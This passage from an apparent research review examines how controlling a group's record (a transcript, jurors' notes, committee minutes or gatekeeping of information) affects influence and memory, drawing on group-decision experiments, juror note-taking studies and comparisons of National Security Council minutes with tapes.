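Facts also seem to carry more weight when one member knows all of them. Brauer et al. (2001) had groups discuss a social group after members had learned about both stereotypical and counterstereotypical behaviours. Discussion generally made the stereotypes more extreme, but less so when one member knew all the counterstereotypical behaviours than when the same behaviours were spread across the group. Groups also discussed these behaviours more and remembered them better when one member knew them all. This is at odds with the simple sampling formula, in which it makes no difference what else the people who know a fact know. A member who knows all the exceptions can see that together they make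 an argument, which may not happen if four people know one each and dismiss it as a fluke.

Two members who share information can steer a group together. Larson, Sargis and Bauman (2004), in *Shared Knowledge and Subgroup Influence During Decision-Making Discussions*, set up groups of four in which two members initially preferred investing in one drug company and two in another. One pair had half of its information in common and the other pair almost none. Groups put more money into the company that the first pair favoured, seemingly because those two could coordinate their case. If Ana sends the transcript only to Ben, she may create a stronger faction rather than reduce her own influence.

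### Being able to check

Ana can also prove what she says. Parks and Cowlin (1996), in *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion*, gave groups of four some facts to read about a familiar or an unfamiliar issue. Only some groups could get written summaries of the facts during the discussion. Those groups accepted a fact into the discussion on one person's word, while the others needed two people to vouch for it. Both effects were stronger when the topic was familiar.

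On the unfamiliar topic, a fact that nobody could verify had more influence on the group's choice when more members vouched for it. When members could verify the facts, one that came from a single person had as much influence as any other.

The summaries in this experiment were available to the whole group. If only Ana can check the record, her colleagues may depend on her even to support facts they remember themselves. Ben's recollection that the second bidder was late on a previous job needs a second person to back it, and Ana is best placed to do so because she can look it up. She can also say nothing and leave it unconfirmed. This is an inference from the experiment, but it suggests that being able to read the record gives its holder power over other people's evidence as well as their own.

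### What gets written down

Most records are shorter than a transcript, so somebody has to choose what goes in. The executives did this as a group. After ranking the candidates, they listed each one's strengths and weaknesses, and Abele and colleagues compared the lists with the videotapes and with what each member had opened on the computer. Multiplying their average rates by the average number of facts gives a rough picture of what survived in a typical group:

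| Number of facts | Opened by one member | Opened by several | Opened by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 44 | 187 | 85 |
| Mentioned | 1.6 | 15.5 | 10.8 |
| Mentioned more than once | 0.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| On the written list | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Private facts made up 14% of the information group members held collectively, about 6% of what they mentioned and about 4% of what they wrote down, so anyone who later relied on the written list would have found very few of them.

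A fact's popularity among executives in general, which the researchers estimated from 576 others who had taken the same course, predicted whether a group would mention it. The number of group members who had opened the fact did not improve that prediction. Once someone had mentioned the fact, though, that number did predict whether the group would repeat it, and repetition predicted whether the group would write it down. Groups wrote down 29% of the facts they had repeated and 14% of those they had mentioned only once.

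In an earlier experiment by Stewart and Stasser (1995), which Abele and colleagues describe, groups showed the same preference in their written summaries, recording private facts less often than shared ones. The gap narrowed when the experimenters openly made each member the expert on a particular area. Groups then left out fewer private facts, presumably because an expert's word could substitute for confirmation by a second member. For Ana's committee, that would mean making Ben responsible for prices and someone else for references, so that members don't need the transcript to be believed.

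A leader can also counter a group's tendency to favor shared facts. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two invented cases to diagnose. Some facts went to all three members, and the rest were divided among them. The teams discussed shared facts more and brought them up earlier. But the team leaders repeated far more of the case information than the others did, and they repeated private facts at a steadily rising rate as the discussion went on. If repetition gets facts written down, as it seemed to among the executives, then a chair who repeats facts influences the minutes even when someone else writes them. A chair who also takes the minutes can influence the record both by repeating facts and by choosing what to write down.

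None of these experiments compared a summary written by one member with one written by all members. They show which facts a group tends to lose even when everyone is present and able to object. A member writing alone would be free to leave out other facts too.

### What the others remember afterwards

A record holder who reads aloud may alter her colleagues' memories as well as their opinions. In *On the Formation of Collective Memories*, Cuc, Ozuru and colleagues (2006) asked people to study stories and recall them alone, then retell them as a group, then recall them alone again. They wanted to know whether a dominant narrator, one person who does most of the telling, could introduce details that only one member had remembered, and whether the others would later recall those details. They argue that conversation does not inevitably produce a shared memory, and that whether it does depends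 partly on the presence of a narrator.

Ana may be both the narrator, who does the telling, and the person the others consider an expert. *The role of narratorship and expertise in social remembering* (2009) reports an attempt to separate the two roles. Groups of three or four studied slightly different versions of a curriculum vitae, then recalled it alone, together and alone again. The experimenters had falsely led each group to believe that one member was an expert. Both the supposed expert and the narrator passed on false memories, but the narrator passed on more. The comparison is not quite even, because the experimenters chose the supposed expert, whereas the narrator seems to have emerged from the conversation.

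This seems at odds with the finding on executives, among whom talking more was unrelated to getting one's way. The most likely explanation is that influencing what a group remembers is different from influencing what it decides. The person who tells the story can shape what everyone thinks was on the candidate's CV without changing whom they would hire. In a hidden profile, though, a change in what people remember about the candidates could easily change whom they choose.

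Deference also follows from beliefs about who had the better view. Gabbert, Memon and Wright (2007), in *I saw it for longer than you*, showed pairs of people a set of pictures and told them that one had seen the pictures for twice as long as the other. In fact, both had looked for the same time, at versions that differed in some details. After they talked, those who believed they had looked for less time were more likely to report details they had heard from their partner but never seen. When asked for the source of these details, they named the pictures about half the time.

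People often have good reason to defer like this. *Memory conformity and the perceived accuracy of self versus other*, a 2012 paper on the same effect, concludes that people rely more or less on someone else's memory depending on the conditions in which each of them saw the material. Trusting Ana's account of last week's meeting is sensible if she is reading it from the transcript. But when she isn't, her colleagues may still defer to her as if she had better information than they do.

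In the picture experiment, the effect worked through who answered first. Ana will often answer first if the others wait for her to look things up. If her colleagues later think they remember the warranty themselves, they will no longer know that it came from her. She will also share that fact with all of them, which raises her centrality and so gives her more standing at the next meeting.

### Supposed experts and stubborn minorities

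The effect of a member's reputation on a group's decision is less clear than its effect on memories. In two experiments with a murder mystery, researchers led some groups to believe, falsely, that the members who held the minority view were experts. In these groups, members of the majority made more accurate private judgments after the discussion, partly because of the minority's questions and partly because the majority thought more closely about the case. But the groups' public decisions were no more accurate, and the supposed experts changed their own minds less than other minority members did.

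That last result matters for the opinion models, in which a member gains influence just by changing their opinion less than the others do. If people change their opinions less when they are treated as the one who knows, Ana's colleagues may increase her influence by deferring to her, even if they also think harder about what she says.

A minority that refuses to change its position can influence a group even when it is plainly wrong. Early Years TV's *Minority Influence* describes the best-known demonstration, published by the psychologist Serge Moscovici in 1969. Groups of six looked at blue slides and named the colour aloud. Two of the six were working for the experimenter and kept calling the slides green. Of the real participants, 32% called at least one slide green. Saying "green" once doesn't show that someone was persuaded, and naming a colour differs from choosing a contractor, but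 these two influenced others without any evidence to support them.

According to Encyclopedia.pub, Moscovici and Nemeth argued in 1974 that one dissenter can be more influential than several because one person is more likely to stay consistent over a long period. A transcript should help Ana stay consistent. Colleagues working from memory may contradict themselves without noticing, and only she could point it out.

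## Jurors who take notes: an old legal worry put to the test

Courts worried about the power of a record holder long before psychologists studied it. In *Sligar v. Bartlett* (1996), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma traced the worry to early common law, when most jurors could not read or write. Courts suspected that the others would revere a "lettered" juror and be too easily persuaded by him, so they banned notes. Such a juror would have had more power than Ana has, because the jurors who could not read could not have checked his notes even with the page in front of them.

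By 1996 the great majority of American courts let the trial judge decide whether jurors could take notes. But some people still argued that a good note-taker may dominate the jury, that a dishonest juror could falsify notes, and that writing distracts jurors from the witnesses. An Oklahoma court was largely unpersuaded, replying that some jurors dominate without notes and that a dishonest juror can lie about a memory just as easily. It also thought writing was more likely to help jurors concentrate on the testimony than to distract them. Judges and lawyers take notes throughout a trial, and the court saw no reason to treat jurors differently.

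Smith (2012), in *Note Taking By the Jury*, a guide for North Carolina judges, lists another objection. Jurors have no overview of the case while they are writing, so they may record interesting sidelights and leave out dull but important facts. This objection seems harder to answer because it also applies to honest and attentive jurors.

### A note about a limp

Jack Sligar sued over injuries from a car crash. During the opening statements his lawyer saw a juror taking notes, and the judge promised to collect them before the jury deliberated. She forgot, and neither side's lawyer reminded her. The jury apparently relied on the notes to some degree, and it found for the defendant. Sligar's side later discovered that the juror had written that she "saw Jack in hall smoking - no limp sometimes". The judge ordered a new trial, an appeal court reversed that order, and the Supreme Court of Oklahoma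 reinstated it.

The juror could have told the others about the limp without writing it down, but because the remark was in her trial notes, a juror who heard her read from them might not have known that no witness had said it. Chief Justice Alma Wilson, who agreed with the result, thought the real error was that the observation had reached the jury room without being in evidence. The majority instead cited the judge's forgotten promise, the unsettled law and the lack of any instruction to the jury about notes.

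Sligar's lawyers would probably never have learned of the remark if the juror had only mentioned it to the others instead of writing it down. Yet in the same decision the court held that jurors' notes are confidential, must not be kept after the verdict, and may be reviewed only in highly extraordinary circumstances. These rules protect the privacy of deliberation, but they also make it unlikely that anyone will discover similar notes in the future.

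To guard against undue influence, the court recommended, but did not require, a model instruction. At the start of the trial, the judge tells jurors that they may take brief notes, which are useful for things like times and distances, and that they must keep them to themselves until they deliberate. At the end, the judge tells them to give "no more or no less weight" to a fellow juror's views just because that juror did or did not take notes. Under the instruction, notes are aids to memory, not official transcripts.

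This comes close to banning only outsized influence, because jurors may still trust a colleague who has better information. If one juror wrote down the time of the crash and another vaguely remembers it, the note deserves more weight on that point. The standard North Carolina instruction, which Smith reproduces, goes further and says that notes deserve no more weight than other jurors' recollections. Jurors who took that literally would ignore a good reason to believe the note.

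Two of the Oklahoma judges objected to the model instruction for a different reason. Justice Hodges, joined by Justice Simms, wrote that it would discourage most jurors from taking notes. He also saw little logic in letting jurors take notes and then collecting the notes before deliberations, when jurors need them. Oklahoma's criminal appeals court had imposed a similar rule since 1973, letting jurors take notes but not use them while deliberating. That rule prevents note-takers from having an advantage in the jury room, but it also removes most of the benefit of taking notes.

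### Random assignment in real trials

None of the judges in *Sligar* cited experimental evidence, although some existed. Heuer and Penrod (1988) had run an experiment in 34 civil and 33 criminal trials in Wisconsin, reported in *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*. They randomly assigned each trial to allow or forbid notes, and did the same for jurors' questions to witnesses. According to *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, the Scottish Government's review of jury research, 29 judges took part and 550 jurors completed questionnaires. Of the 260 jurors allowed notes, 172 took them.

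A second experiment used the same method on a larger scale. Heuer and Penrod's *Trial Complexity* (1994), one of the papers on this experiment, describes 75 civil and 85 criminal trials, with 103 judges. Their *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (1996) sums up both experiments. Jurors' notes were accurate and favoured neither side, and note-takers did not have undue influence over jurors who took none. But the notes did not improve recall.

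Heuer and Penrod's evidence carries weight because it comes from 227 real trials, but they measured influence through questionnaires that jurors, judges and lawyers filled in afterwards. Only the jurors had been in the jury room, so the researchers had to rely on jurors' impressions of who dominated the discussion. The study of groups discussing film clips suggested that such impressions can be wrong. A juror who lost an argument to someone with a notebook may remember only having changed their mind, and not the other juror's influence.

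Heuer and Penrod randomly assigned which trials allowed notes, but within those trials each juror decided whether to take any. Comparing trials with and without notes is therefore a fair test of how permission to take notes affects a jury as a whole. Differences between note-takers and other jurors on the same jury are weaker evidence of how notes affect a juror, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

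The result on recall shows how much the measurement method can matter. In the Wisconsin experiment, jurors could take the questionnaire home, and completed it 2.1 days after the trial on average, without their notes. In the national experiment, jurors answered before leaving the courthouse, but researchers asked them only how well they thought they remembered the evidence. The Scottish Government's review describes a small experiment by Hope and colleagues that casts doubt on such self-ratings. Jurors who took notes in a structured notebook did better on a memory test than jurors who took ordinary notes or none, yet all three groups rated their memories about equally.

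Laboratory experiments with proper memory tests have nearly all found that notes help. In Rosenhan, Eisner and Robinson's *Notetaking Can Aid Juror Recall* (1994), 144 students watched 75 minutes of lawyers' opening speeches, and those who could take notes remembered more. Those who took more notes, and organised them better, also had better recall. So studies of real trials probably failed to find better recall because their questionnaires measured it poorly. The same could be true of their failure to find undue influence, but no better measurements of that exist.

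Notes can also change what a jury decides. In *The effects of jury size, evidence complexity, and note taking*, Horowitz and Bordens (2002) showed 567 people a civil trial and had them deliberate in juries of six or twelve. When there were several plaintiffs, the six-person juries without notes awarded the most compensation. Either everyone on a jury could take notes or nobody could, so the study doesn't show how much influence a juror would have as the only one with notes.

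One of these experiments compared note-taking with having a transcript, as Ana does. According to the Scottish Government's review, Horowitz and ForsterLee showed 195 people a one-hour civil trial with four plaintiffs whose claims differed in strength. Some took notes, and some received a full transcript to use in their deliberations. Both groups remembered the evidence better than people with neither, but only the note-taking juries were better at reaching the legally correct result. The researchers suspected that the transcript was too long to navigate. If they were right, Ana may be a better source of quotations than her colleagues without being a better judge of the bids, and her committee should not confuse the two. A keyword-searchable transcript might help her more than a paper one.

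### Sixty juries watch the same trial

Heuer and Penrod also had the difficulty that every jury heard a different case. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) avoided this in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* by showing sixty juries of eight the same videotaped trial. The 480 participants had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty. At the armed robbery trial they watched, two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and which identifies a person less precisely than ordinary DNA. Ten juries had no aids. The other fifty could take notes, and some of these also had a checklist, a notebook of background materials or the chance to question the experts.

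Of the 400 people who could take notes, 351 (88%) did. Dann and colleagues give a similar figure, 87%, for Heuer and Penrod's national experiment. In the ten juries that had notes and no other aid, jurors wrote 270 words on average, and the most prolific wrote 1,089. The trial lasted 70 minutes, so a full transcript would probably run to about ten thousand words, and even the longest set of notes recorded only a small part of what was said.

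The researchers filmed the deliberations and counted every time a juror openly referred to notes. They counted 142 references, an average of 2.84 per jury. About three quarters concerned facts or evidence, and the rest concerned the judge's instructions. Only one was wrong, because a juror had written down the wrong surname for a witness.

That is reassuring about accuracy, but a person can mislead a group by reading out accurate notes selectively. The count also leaves out silent use, such as a juror glancing down to find the right figure and then stating it with confidence.

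Jurors with more education were more likely to take notes. Among those who had not finished high school, 40% took notes, compared with 81% of high school graduates, 89% of people with some college education, 91% of college graduates and 98% of people with postgraduate education. More educated jurors also understood the DNA evidence better. If note-takers had been more influential, education could have been the reason, and some of the extra influence would have been deserved.

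This makes Heuer and Penrod's result a little more convincing. If their note-takers were also the better educated jurors, one would expect them to have more influence even if the notes did nothing, yet the questionnaires showed no sign that they had too much influence. But other differences between the jurors may have hidden an advantage that came from the notes. In the DNA study, 42% of the jurors who took no notes said they did not need them, and jurors who trust their memories may speak with more assurance than those who write everything down.

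After deliberating, juries that could take notes scored no better on understanding the DNA evidence than juries without any aids. Juries that had both notes and a prepared notebook, which contained the experts' slides and a glossary, scored better than juries that had only notes. The slides may have been easier to learn from than the jurors' own notes. Jurors with the notebook also all had the same slides, so nobody had to take a colleague's word for what an expert had shown, which would be useful in a committee too.

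### One notepad or seven

The early courts feared one literate juror among eleven who could not read. In the modern experiments, nearly everyone could write and most took notes. A jury of twelve would have about eight note-takers at the Wisconsin rate, and a jury of eight would have seven at the rate in the DNA study. If jurors decide independently whether to take notes, the chance that a jury of twelve has exactly one note-taker is below one in ten thousand, even at the lower Wisconsin rate.

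The report's earlier model of how often facts come up shows why the number matters. Suppose, using invented percentages, that each of eight jurors brings up 60% of the facts with notes and 30% without. If everyone spoke equally, each juror would supply 12.5% of the mentions.

| Share of all mentions | One juror has notes | Four have notes | Seven have notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each juror with notes | 22% | 17% | 13% |
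| Each juror without notes | 11% | 8% | 7% |

A juror with notes always supplies twice as much as a juror without them, and a good comparison of the two groups could detect that. But when seven jurors have notes, each supplies barely more than an equal share and any of them can correct the others, so it would be difficult for one to dominate the jury, however much notes help. Heuer and Penrod's result is therefore decent evidence that letting everyone take notes does not create a dominant juror, but it is very little evidence about what would happen if only one juror had a notepad.

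When seven jurors have notepads, the eighth, who has none, has about half of an equal share. Real juries provide some evidence for this. Young, Cameron and Tinsley (1999), in *Juries in Criminal Trials*, interviewed 312 people who had served in 48 trials in New Zealand. The Scottish Government's review reports that 234 of them had taken notes, and that some said jurors with few or no notes tended to contribute less. But shy or uninterested people may both write less and speak less, so the notes need not be the cause. Some jurors also said they didn't know how to take notes, so being allowed a notepad may not have helped them much.

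Having several records can also cause problems. In interviews with 175 jurors in New South Wales, which the same review describes, two jurors from different trials said that inconsistencies between people's notes had caused disagreement. Another described a colleague who filled 17 exercise books and wanted the jury to work through all of them. That is only one anecdote, but it is the closest example in this research to the juror the old courts worried about. When notes conflict, jurors at least know that somebody has made a mistake, which Ana's colleagues could miss if she had the only record and it was wrong.

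The structured notebooks that Hope and colleagues tested could reduce the differences between jurors. They have a section for each witness, with separate space for each side's questions, so even a poor note-taker knows what to write where. In a later experiment with 130 students and former students, people using such a notebook recorded more correct details and made fewer mistakes than people taking ordinary notes. Neither experiment tested whether the notebooks made jurors' influence more equal.

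### Can notes protect a juror from other people's mistakes?

If notes make jurors less dependent on their colleagues' memories, jurors who have them should be harder to mislead. Thorley, Beaton and colleagues tested this on 124 psychology students in *Misinformation encountered during a simulated jury deliberation can distort jurors' memory* (2020). The students watched half an hour of footage from a real murder trial, in which the defence argued that the defendant's wife had shot herself. Half could take notes and consult them until the end of the experiment. Everyone then read a transcript that they believed was part of a real jury's deliberation. For half the students, the transcript included six false statements that helped the prosecution, such as a juror's claim that a witness had said the defendant had a bad temper. Nobody in the transcript challenged these statements.

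Students who had read the false statements later attributed 31% of them to the trial itself, compared with 13% among students who had not read them. The 31% figure was the same for students with notes and those without.

The notes were highly accurate but short. Students wrote about 110 words on average, which covered only around five of the twelve true facts on the memory test. Thorley and colleagues suggest that when students read something they had not written down, they may have assumed that they had missed it. Unlike notes that leave out most of the trial, a complete transcript can show that a witness never said something. If Ben misremembers a promise from the second bidder, Ana can search the transcript of last week's meeting and establish that nobody mentioned one. The juror experiments never gave one person alone this power to refute what others remember.

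The effect on verdicts is less clear. The false statements did not raise the share of guilty verdicts, which was about 42% overall and similar in all the groups. Among the students who read the false statements, those who attributed more of them to the trial were more likely to vote guilty. But students gave their verdicts before they took the memory test, so some may have decided that the man was guilty and then found it easy to believe that a witness had mentioned his temper. The students also read the deliberation alone at a computer, where they could not ask anybody which witness had mentioned it.

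Thorley and colleagues tested whether notes protect the person who has them, but the old legal worry was about their effect on the other jurors. Pratt and Maass (2020), in *The Influence of a Juror's Note-Taking on Other Jurors' Memories for Testimony*, proposed a more direct test of that worry. Participants would watch testimony, then deliberate with someone secretly working for the researchers, whose notes contained false details. Pratt and Maass predicted that participants' verdicts and memories would shift towards the notes. Their conference abstract describes this plan but reports no results. It also cites Heuer and Penrod's Wisconsin experiment as evidence that note-takers sway other jurors, although that experiment found no undue influence.

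People often absorb false details from a partner who has no notes, so even if the prediction came true, it would not show that the notes were responsible. The experiment would need a second version in which the same person makes the same mistakes from memory. To find out whether true notes also give a juror too much influence, researchers could give the only notepad on each mock jury to a randomly chosen member, which would control for differences in education. They could then compare how often the verdict matched that juror's first preference with how often it did in juries where everyone or nobody had a notepad.

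## Minutes and gatekeepers: case studies of real committees

Unlike a juror's notes, which are normally read only in the jury room, a committee's minutes circulate, and people who missed the meeting act on them. Checking minutes requires a recording of the same meeting, but researchers seldom have both because a committee with a recording hardly needs detailed minutes. The US National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, is an exception, because Presidents Kennedy and Nixon secretly taped some of its meetings. In *Minutes of History*, Gibson (2022) compared the tapes of four meetings with what people in the room wrote down. The staff who took the official minutes did not know about the recorder.

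| Meeting | Who wrote | Words written per 100 spoken |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 1962 (Cuban missile crisis) | McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | 6 |
| 23 October 1962 (the same meeting) | John McCone, director of the CIA | 8 |
| 25 October 1962 (Cuban missile crisis) and 2 October 1963 (Vietnam) | Bromley Smith, the council's executive secretary | 24 to 25 |
| 26 February 1971 (Vietnam and the Middle East) | An unnamed member of Nixon's staff | 32 |

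A ninety-minute meeting like Ana's might run to 13,000 words. At these rates, Bundy would have written about 800 words on it and Smith about 3,200. Smith was writing for people who had not been there, while Bundy and McCone were taking part in the crisis and mostly noted what they would have to act on.

### From talk to notes to minutes

Gibson sorts what the minute-takers did into preserving, deleting, transforming and adding. The Vietnam meeting is the most revealing because Smith's three pages of handwritten notes survive. Everything in the notes reached the minutes, so Smith did his deleting during the meeting. He then seems to have written the minutes from the notes without drawing on his memory, much as an AI agent has only its summary to work from after compaction.

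Smith kept the order of the conversation and some memorable phrases, such as Kennedy's complaint that a line denying any disagreement in the government was "fluffy". He dropped hesitations, hedges and most short remarks, even when they made a new point. To save time he also left out grammatical subjects and words like "can" and "should", which he had to supply again when he typed up the minutes:

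| On the tape | In Smith's notes | In the minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy: "I think most of us really are in agreement now" | "most in agreement" | "Most of the officials involved are in agreement" |
| Kennedy: "we can all sign onto this paper" | "all sign on" | "We must all sign on" |
| Kennedy: "we ought to appear to be pretty general agreement" | "agreement" | "we are agreed" |
| Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, on a colleague: "he's not prepared to make any statement" | "Bell to say nothing" | "Bell should say nothing" |

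Each change is small, but together they make the council look more united and decisive than it was. Kennedy wanted his advisers to appear to agree, and they do in the minutes. Gibson suspects that Smith was protecting the council's image but says it would take more data to confirm this. Whether or not Smith intended it, people who rely on the minutes are misled in much the same way.

Most of what Smith added was harmless, such as the name of a ship that everyone in the room could identify, but sometimes he guessed. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that the United Nations would study the council's public statement closely, so it should not suggest that the United States cared only about winning the war. In the minutes, Ball says that he and Secretary of State Dean Rusk want to stress "the moral issues involved". Ball had mentioned neither morality nor Rusk. Kennedy had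 just brought up morality, and Bundy had brought up Rusk.

One addition to the minutes is harder to explain as a guess. Bundy worried aloud that Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, would object to the statement, and the matter was soon dropped. Smith's note reads only "Bundy — Lodge view". In the minutes, however, Bundy also suggests telling Lodge that there had been no time to consult him and that the statement would meet his requirements, which nobody says on the tape. Gibson thinks Bundy may have asked for the change when he reviewed the minutes. If so, the common safeguard of letting members check a draft also lets them improve the record of their own part in the meeting.

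### How disagreement disappeared

On 25 October 1962, during the US naval blockade of Cuba, Kennedy's advisers discussed whether to stop the *Völkerfreundschaft*, an East German passenger ship carrying about 1,500 people. Kennedy was reluctant, mainly because the UN secretary-general was trying to mediate and had asked both sides to avoid a confrontation. Smith recorded that reason every time it came up.

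Smith left out the arguments that several people made for stopping the ship. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen said that stopping it would show resolve without directly engaging Soviet prestige. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon warned against giving the communist countries evidence that the blockade was not stopping ships. Bundy objected that the navy could hardly call the blockade effective if this ship got through. Kennedy said that they would have to prove sooner or later that the blockade worked.

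He also cut material against stopping the ship. McNamara, Rusk and both Kennedy brothers mentioned the passengers or the danger of sinking the ship, but this worry appears only once in the minutes. He may therefore have made some of the cuts just to avoid repetition. But later readers can still find that worry in the minutes, while the case for stopping the ship is missing.

Smith also turned a suggestion into a decision. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, had set out a rambling plan that included letting the ship pass. The president tried to restate it, saying "if we followed your uh point, Bobby, we'd let the East German ship go". Smith wrote in the minutes that "the President decided that we should not stop the East German ship". This is the only decision in the minutes of that meeting, and nobody makes it on the tape, although the president did later let the ship through.

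Dillon had restated part of the same plan, and Smith recorded it as Dillon's own preference. In the minutes, Robert Kennedy seems to have two allies, including the president, but both men were only checking that they had understood him. Anyone counting supporters would count one man's opinion three times. This is the same mistake as treating a repeated estimate as a new one, but here the repetition is hidden, so even a careful reader could not correct for it.

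The opposite mistake appears in the minutes from 1971. The secretary of state, William Rogers, said that the Arabs were unlikely to be the first to resume fighting along the Suez Canal, and his subordinate Joseph Sisco repeated the point, but the minutes credited it to Sisco alone. Like Smith, the minute-taker left out most brief expressions of agreement, so a reader cannot tell how much support an opinion had.

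These minutes are also easier to mistake for a full account. They look like a play script, with each speaker's name followed by a colon and words in the first person, although the writer wrote only 32 words for every 100 spoken. Smith's minutes of the missile-crisis meetings were more obviously summaries, yet Gibson quotes a scholar who worked from them before the tapes became available and described them as "essentially transcripts of the meetings".

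Gibson also reviews three earlier comparisons of recordings with official records. In the one closest to an ordinary committee, Laura Stark (2012) studied institutional review boards, which decide whether research on human subjects may go ahead. Their minutes made each board look united by playing down disagreement. Stef Slembrouck (1992) found that the official reports of debates in the British Parliament left out hedges such as "I think" and failed attempts to get a word in. Mary Bucholtz (2000) compared a police transcript of an interrogation with the tape. An officer had tried to strike a deal with the suspect to get him to talk, and the transcript hid much of this, mainly by marking key remarks as "unintelligible".

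The police had an obvious interest in how that interrogation looked. In the other cases it is less clear who gained. A committee's members, including those who lost the argument, may all prefer to look united, in which case none of them has a reason to complain about the minutes.

Leaving disagreement out of the minutes could still affect what a committee does next. Suppose Ben argued against the cheapest bidder last week, but Ana recorded only that the committee was leaning towards it. If Ben objects today, he will seem to be reopening a settled question, and members who have forgotten his argument will find no reminder of it in the minutes. However, none of these comparisons included the later decisions of people who read the minutes. They show that a minute-taker has the opportunity to influence a group, but not how much influence results.

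### Whose side the writer was on

Smith does not seem to have used the minutes to promote his own opinions. The president, if anyone, gained from Smith's changes, because the minutes recorded the president's reluctance to stop the ship as a decision, with no arguments against it. So writing a group's record may benefit whoever the writer works for. If Ana's boss chaired the committee, the minutes might favour the boss's preferred bidder even if Ana didn't care which one won.

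McCone had more of a stake in what he wrote. His minutes of 23 October record an "action" by which General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed to take up the CIA's request for a place in the military's planning staff and war room. This agreement is neither on the tape nor in Bundy's minutes. The two men may have reached it too quietly for the microphone to pick up, or outside the meeting. Either way, Gibson notes, McCone gave it the same standing as what the whole group had discussed and decided.

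But McCone and Bundy, writing separately, agreed about what the group had decided. Gibson counts five decisions, and Kennedy clearly stated his approval of only one. When McNamara asked for more surveillance flights over Cuba, Kennedy doubted that they were necessary. After some persuasion he said, "why don't we do this filming thing then anyway", and McCone and Bundy both wrote that the flights were approved. Since both records include the approval, people in the room probably understood the remark that way, and it is unlikely that one writer invented it.

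However, two records can omit the same things. Neither man mentioned McNamara's repeated wish to intercept only a ship carrying offensive weapons, which would provide further evidence against the Soviets. Both also left out Kennedy's admission, which he had indicated was off the record, that the blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba. A second minute-taker on Ana's committee would be a good check on her private interests, but would do little to stop the minutes from omitting what the whole committee would rather forget.

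### Minutes that influenced a vote

*Meeting minutes as symbolic action* (McEachern, 1998), an ethnographic study of a theatre organisation, describes how an administrator used the minutes of a board meeting to influence the directors to vote to disband it. Giving every director a copy would not have prevented this, since the minutes could influence only people who read them.

Of the studies of working institutions covered here, this one comes closest to showing that a record holder steered a decision. But an administrator usually has other ways to influence a board, such as setting the agenda or talking to directors privately, and the theatre might have closed whatever the minutes contained. An observer can trace how language from the minutes entered the board's discussion, but can't rerun the vote with minutes written by someone else.

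Published cases of this kind may also not be representative, because people are more likely to write about a theatre whose board votes to disband it than about minutes that a board filed and ignored. A collection of such cases can therefore show that minutes sometimes sway a vote, but not how often they do.

### Standing between the board and the suppliers

A person can also filter information before it reaches the meeting. Andrew Pettigrew studied four decisions to buy computers at a large English firm between 1957 and 1968. Several suppliers competed for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. Markus and Pfeffer write in *Power and the Design and Implementation of Accounting and Control Systems* (1981) that his 1972 paper on the firm demonstrated that someone well placed in the flow of information could tilt a purchase towards the computer he preferred. In *The Industrial Purchasing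 Decision as a Political Process* (1975), Pettigrew calls such people gatekeepers and concludes that they can shape the outcome of a purchase in line with their position in the firm's politics.

A gatekeeper has more power than Ana has with her transcript. Her colleagues attended last week's meeting and may remember enough to notice a distortion. If she alone had met the bidders, the others would have nothing to check her account against.

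Measuring this kind of filtering requires comparing what the gatekeeper receives with what he passes on. Counting the favourable and unfavourable remarks about each supplier in the reports that reach the board isn't enough, because an honest adviser with good reasons to prefer one computer would also say more in its favour. The sign of outsized influence would be that the gatekeeper passed on his favourite's strengths but held back equally important strengths of its rivals.

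*The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process* reports that suppliers differed in their access to the firm's powerful people and in how well they understood its politics. A supplier who identified the gatekeeper could concentrate on winning him over, so some of the gatekeeper's apparent influence may have been the supplier's.

Markus and Pfeffer describe a company that changed who could read its records. At Golden Triangle Corporation, a chemical and energy company, accountants in each division had stored transactions however they liked and sent headquarters only summaries. In 1975 the company introduced a system in its largest division that would let headquarters read the transactions directly. The system ran into trouble immediately, and the trouble lasted at least four years. Markus and Pfeffer attribute this to the system threatening the divisions' power. People might also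 resist a new accounting system because it is slow or makes extra work, so the case is better evidence that employees believed the records gave them power than that the records actually did.

They also cite a welfare agency where administrators became more powerful after introducing an automated system for tracking cases. The system helped them attract money from outsiders, who took the system itself as evidence of good performance, although it did not make the agency more efficient. This fits the definition of outsized influence unusually well, because the administrators gained from having the record and not from anything they learned from it. But the people they impressed were outside funders, who could not see the agency's work as easily as a colleague could.

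### How much control of information counts

Surveys can compare many purchases, including those in which nobody noticed a gatekeeper. Dawes, Lee and Dowling (1998), in *Information Control and Influence in Emergent Buying Centers*, studied firms that had recently bought an expensive and complex technological product. A buying centre is the group of people in a firm who take part in a purchase, and an emergent one forms around the purchase instead of following the organisation chart. The researchers tested how far a member's influence depended on control of information, the member's personal attributes and the organisation's structure. Personal attributes mattered most, but control of information also had an effect.

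This is a useful corrective to the case studies, which focus on the gatekeeper. That focus makes it easy to credit the role with influence that came from the person's expertise or standing. If the survey is right, replacing Ana with a less capable colleague would change the committee's decision more than taking away her transcript.

However, the effects of personal attributes and control of information are hard to separate. If Ana's colleagues come to regard her as the expert on roofing because she has looked up so many answers for them, a survey of expertise would count part of the transcript's effect as a personal attribute and understate the importance of controlling information.

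Influence may also come before control of information. *Buying centre members' information control and complex organizational buying* (2020), a survey of 294 members of buying groups in Sri Lanka, treats expertise, formal position and the respect of colleagues as three kinds of power that cause information control. People tend to send information to members who are already influential, so a member could have both influence and the best files without the files having caused the influence. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show which came first.

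The way committees choose a minute-taker could distort the comparison. Note-taking will seem to confer more influence than it does if they give the job to somebody they already trust, and less if they give it to a junior member. At the National Security Council, Smith, who was there to assist the president's advisers, took the official minutes, while Bundy and McCone were already powerful before they wrote anything.

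## Language-model groups: when agents yield to a peer

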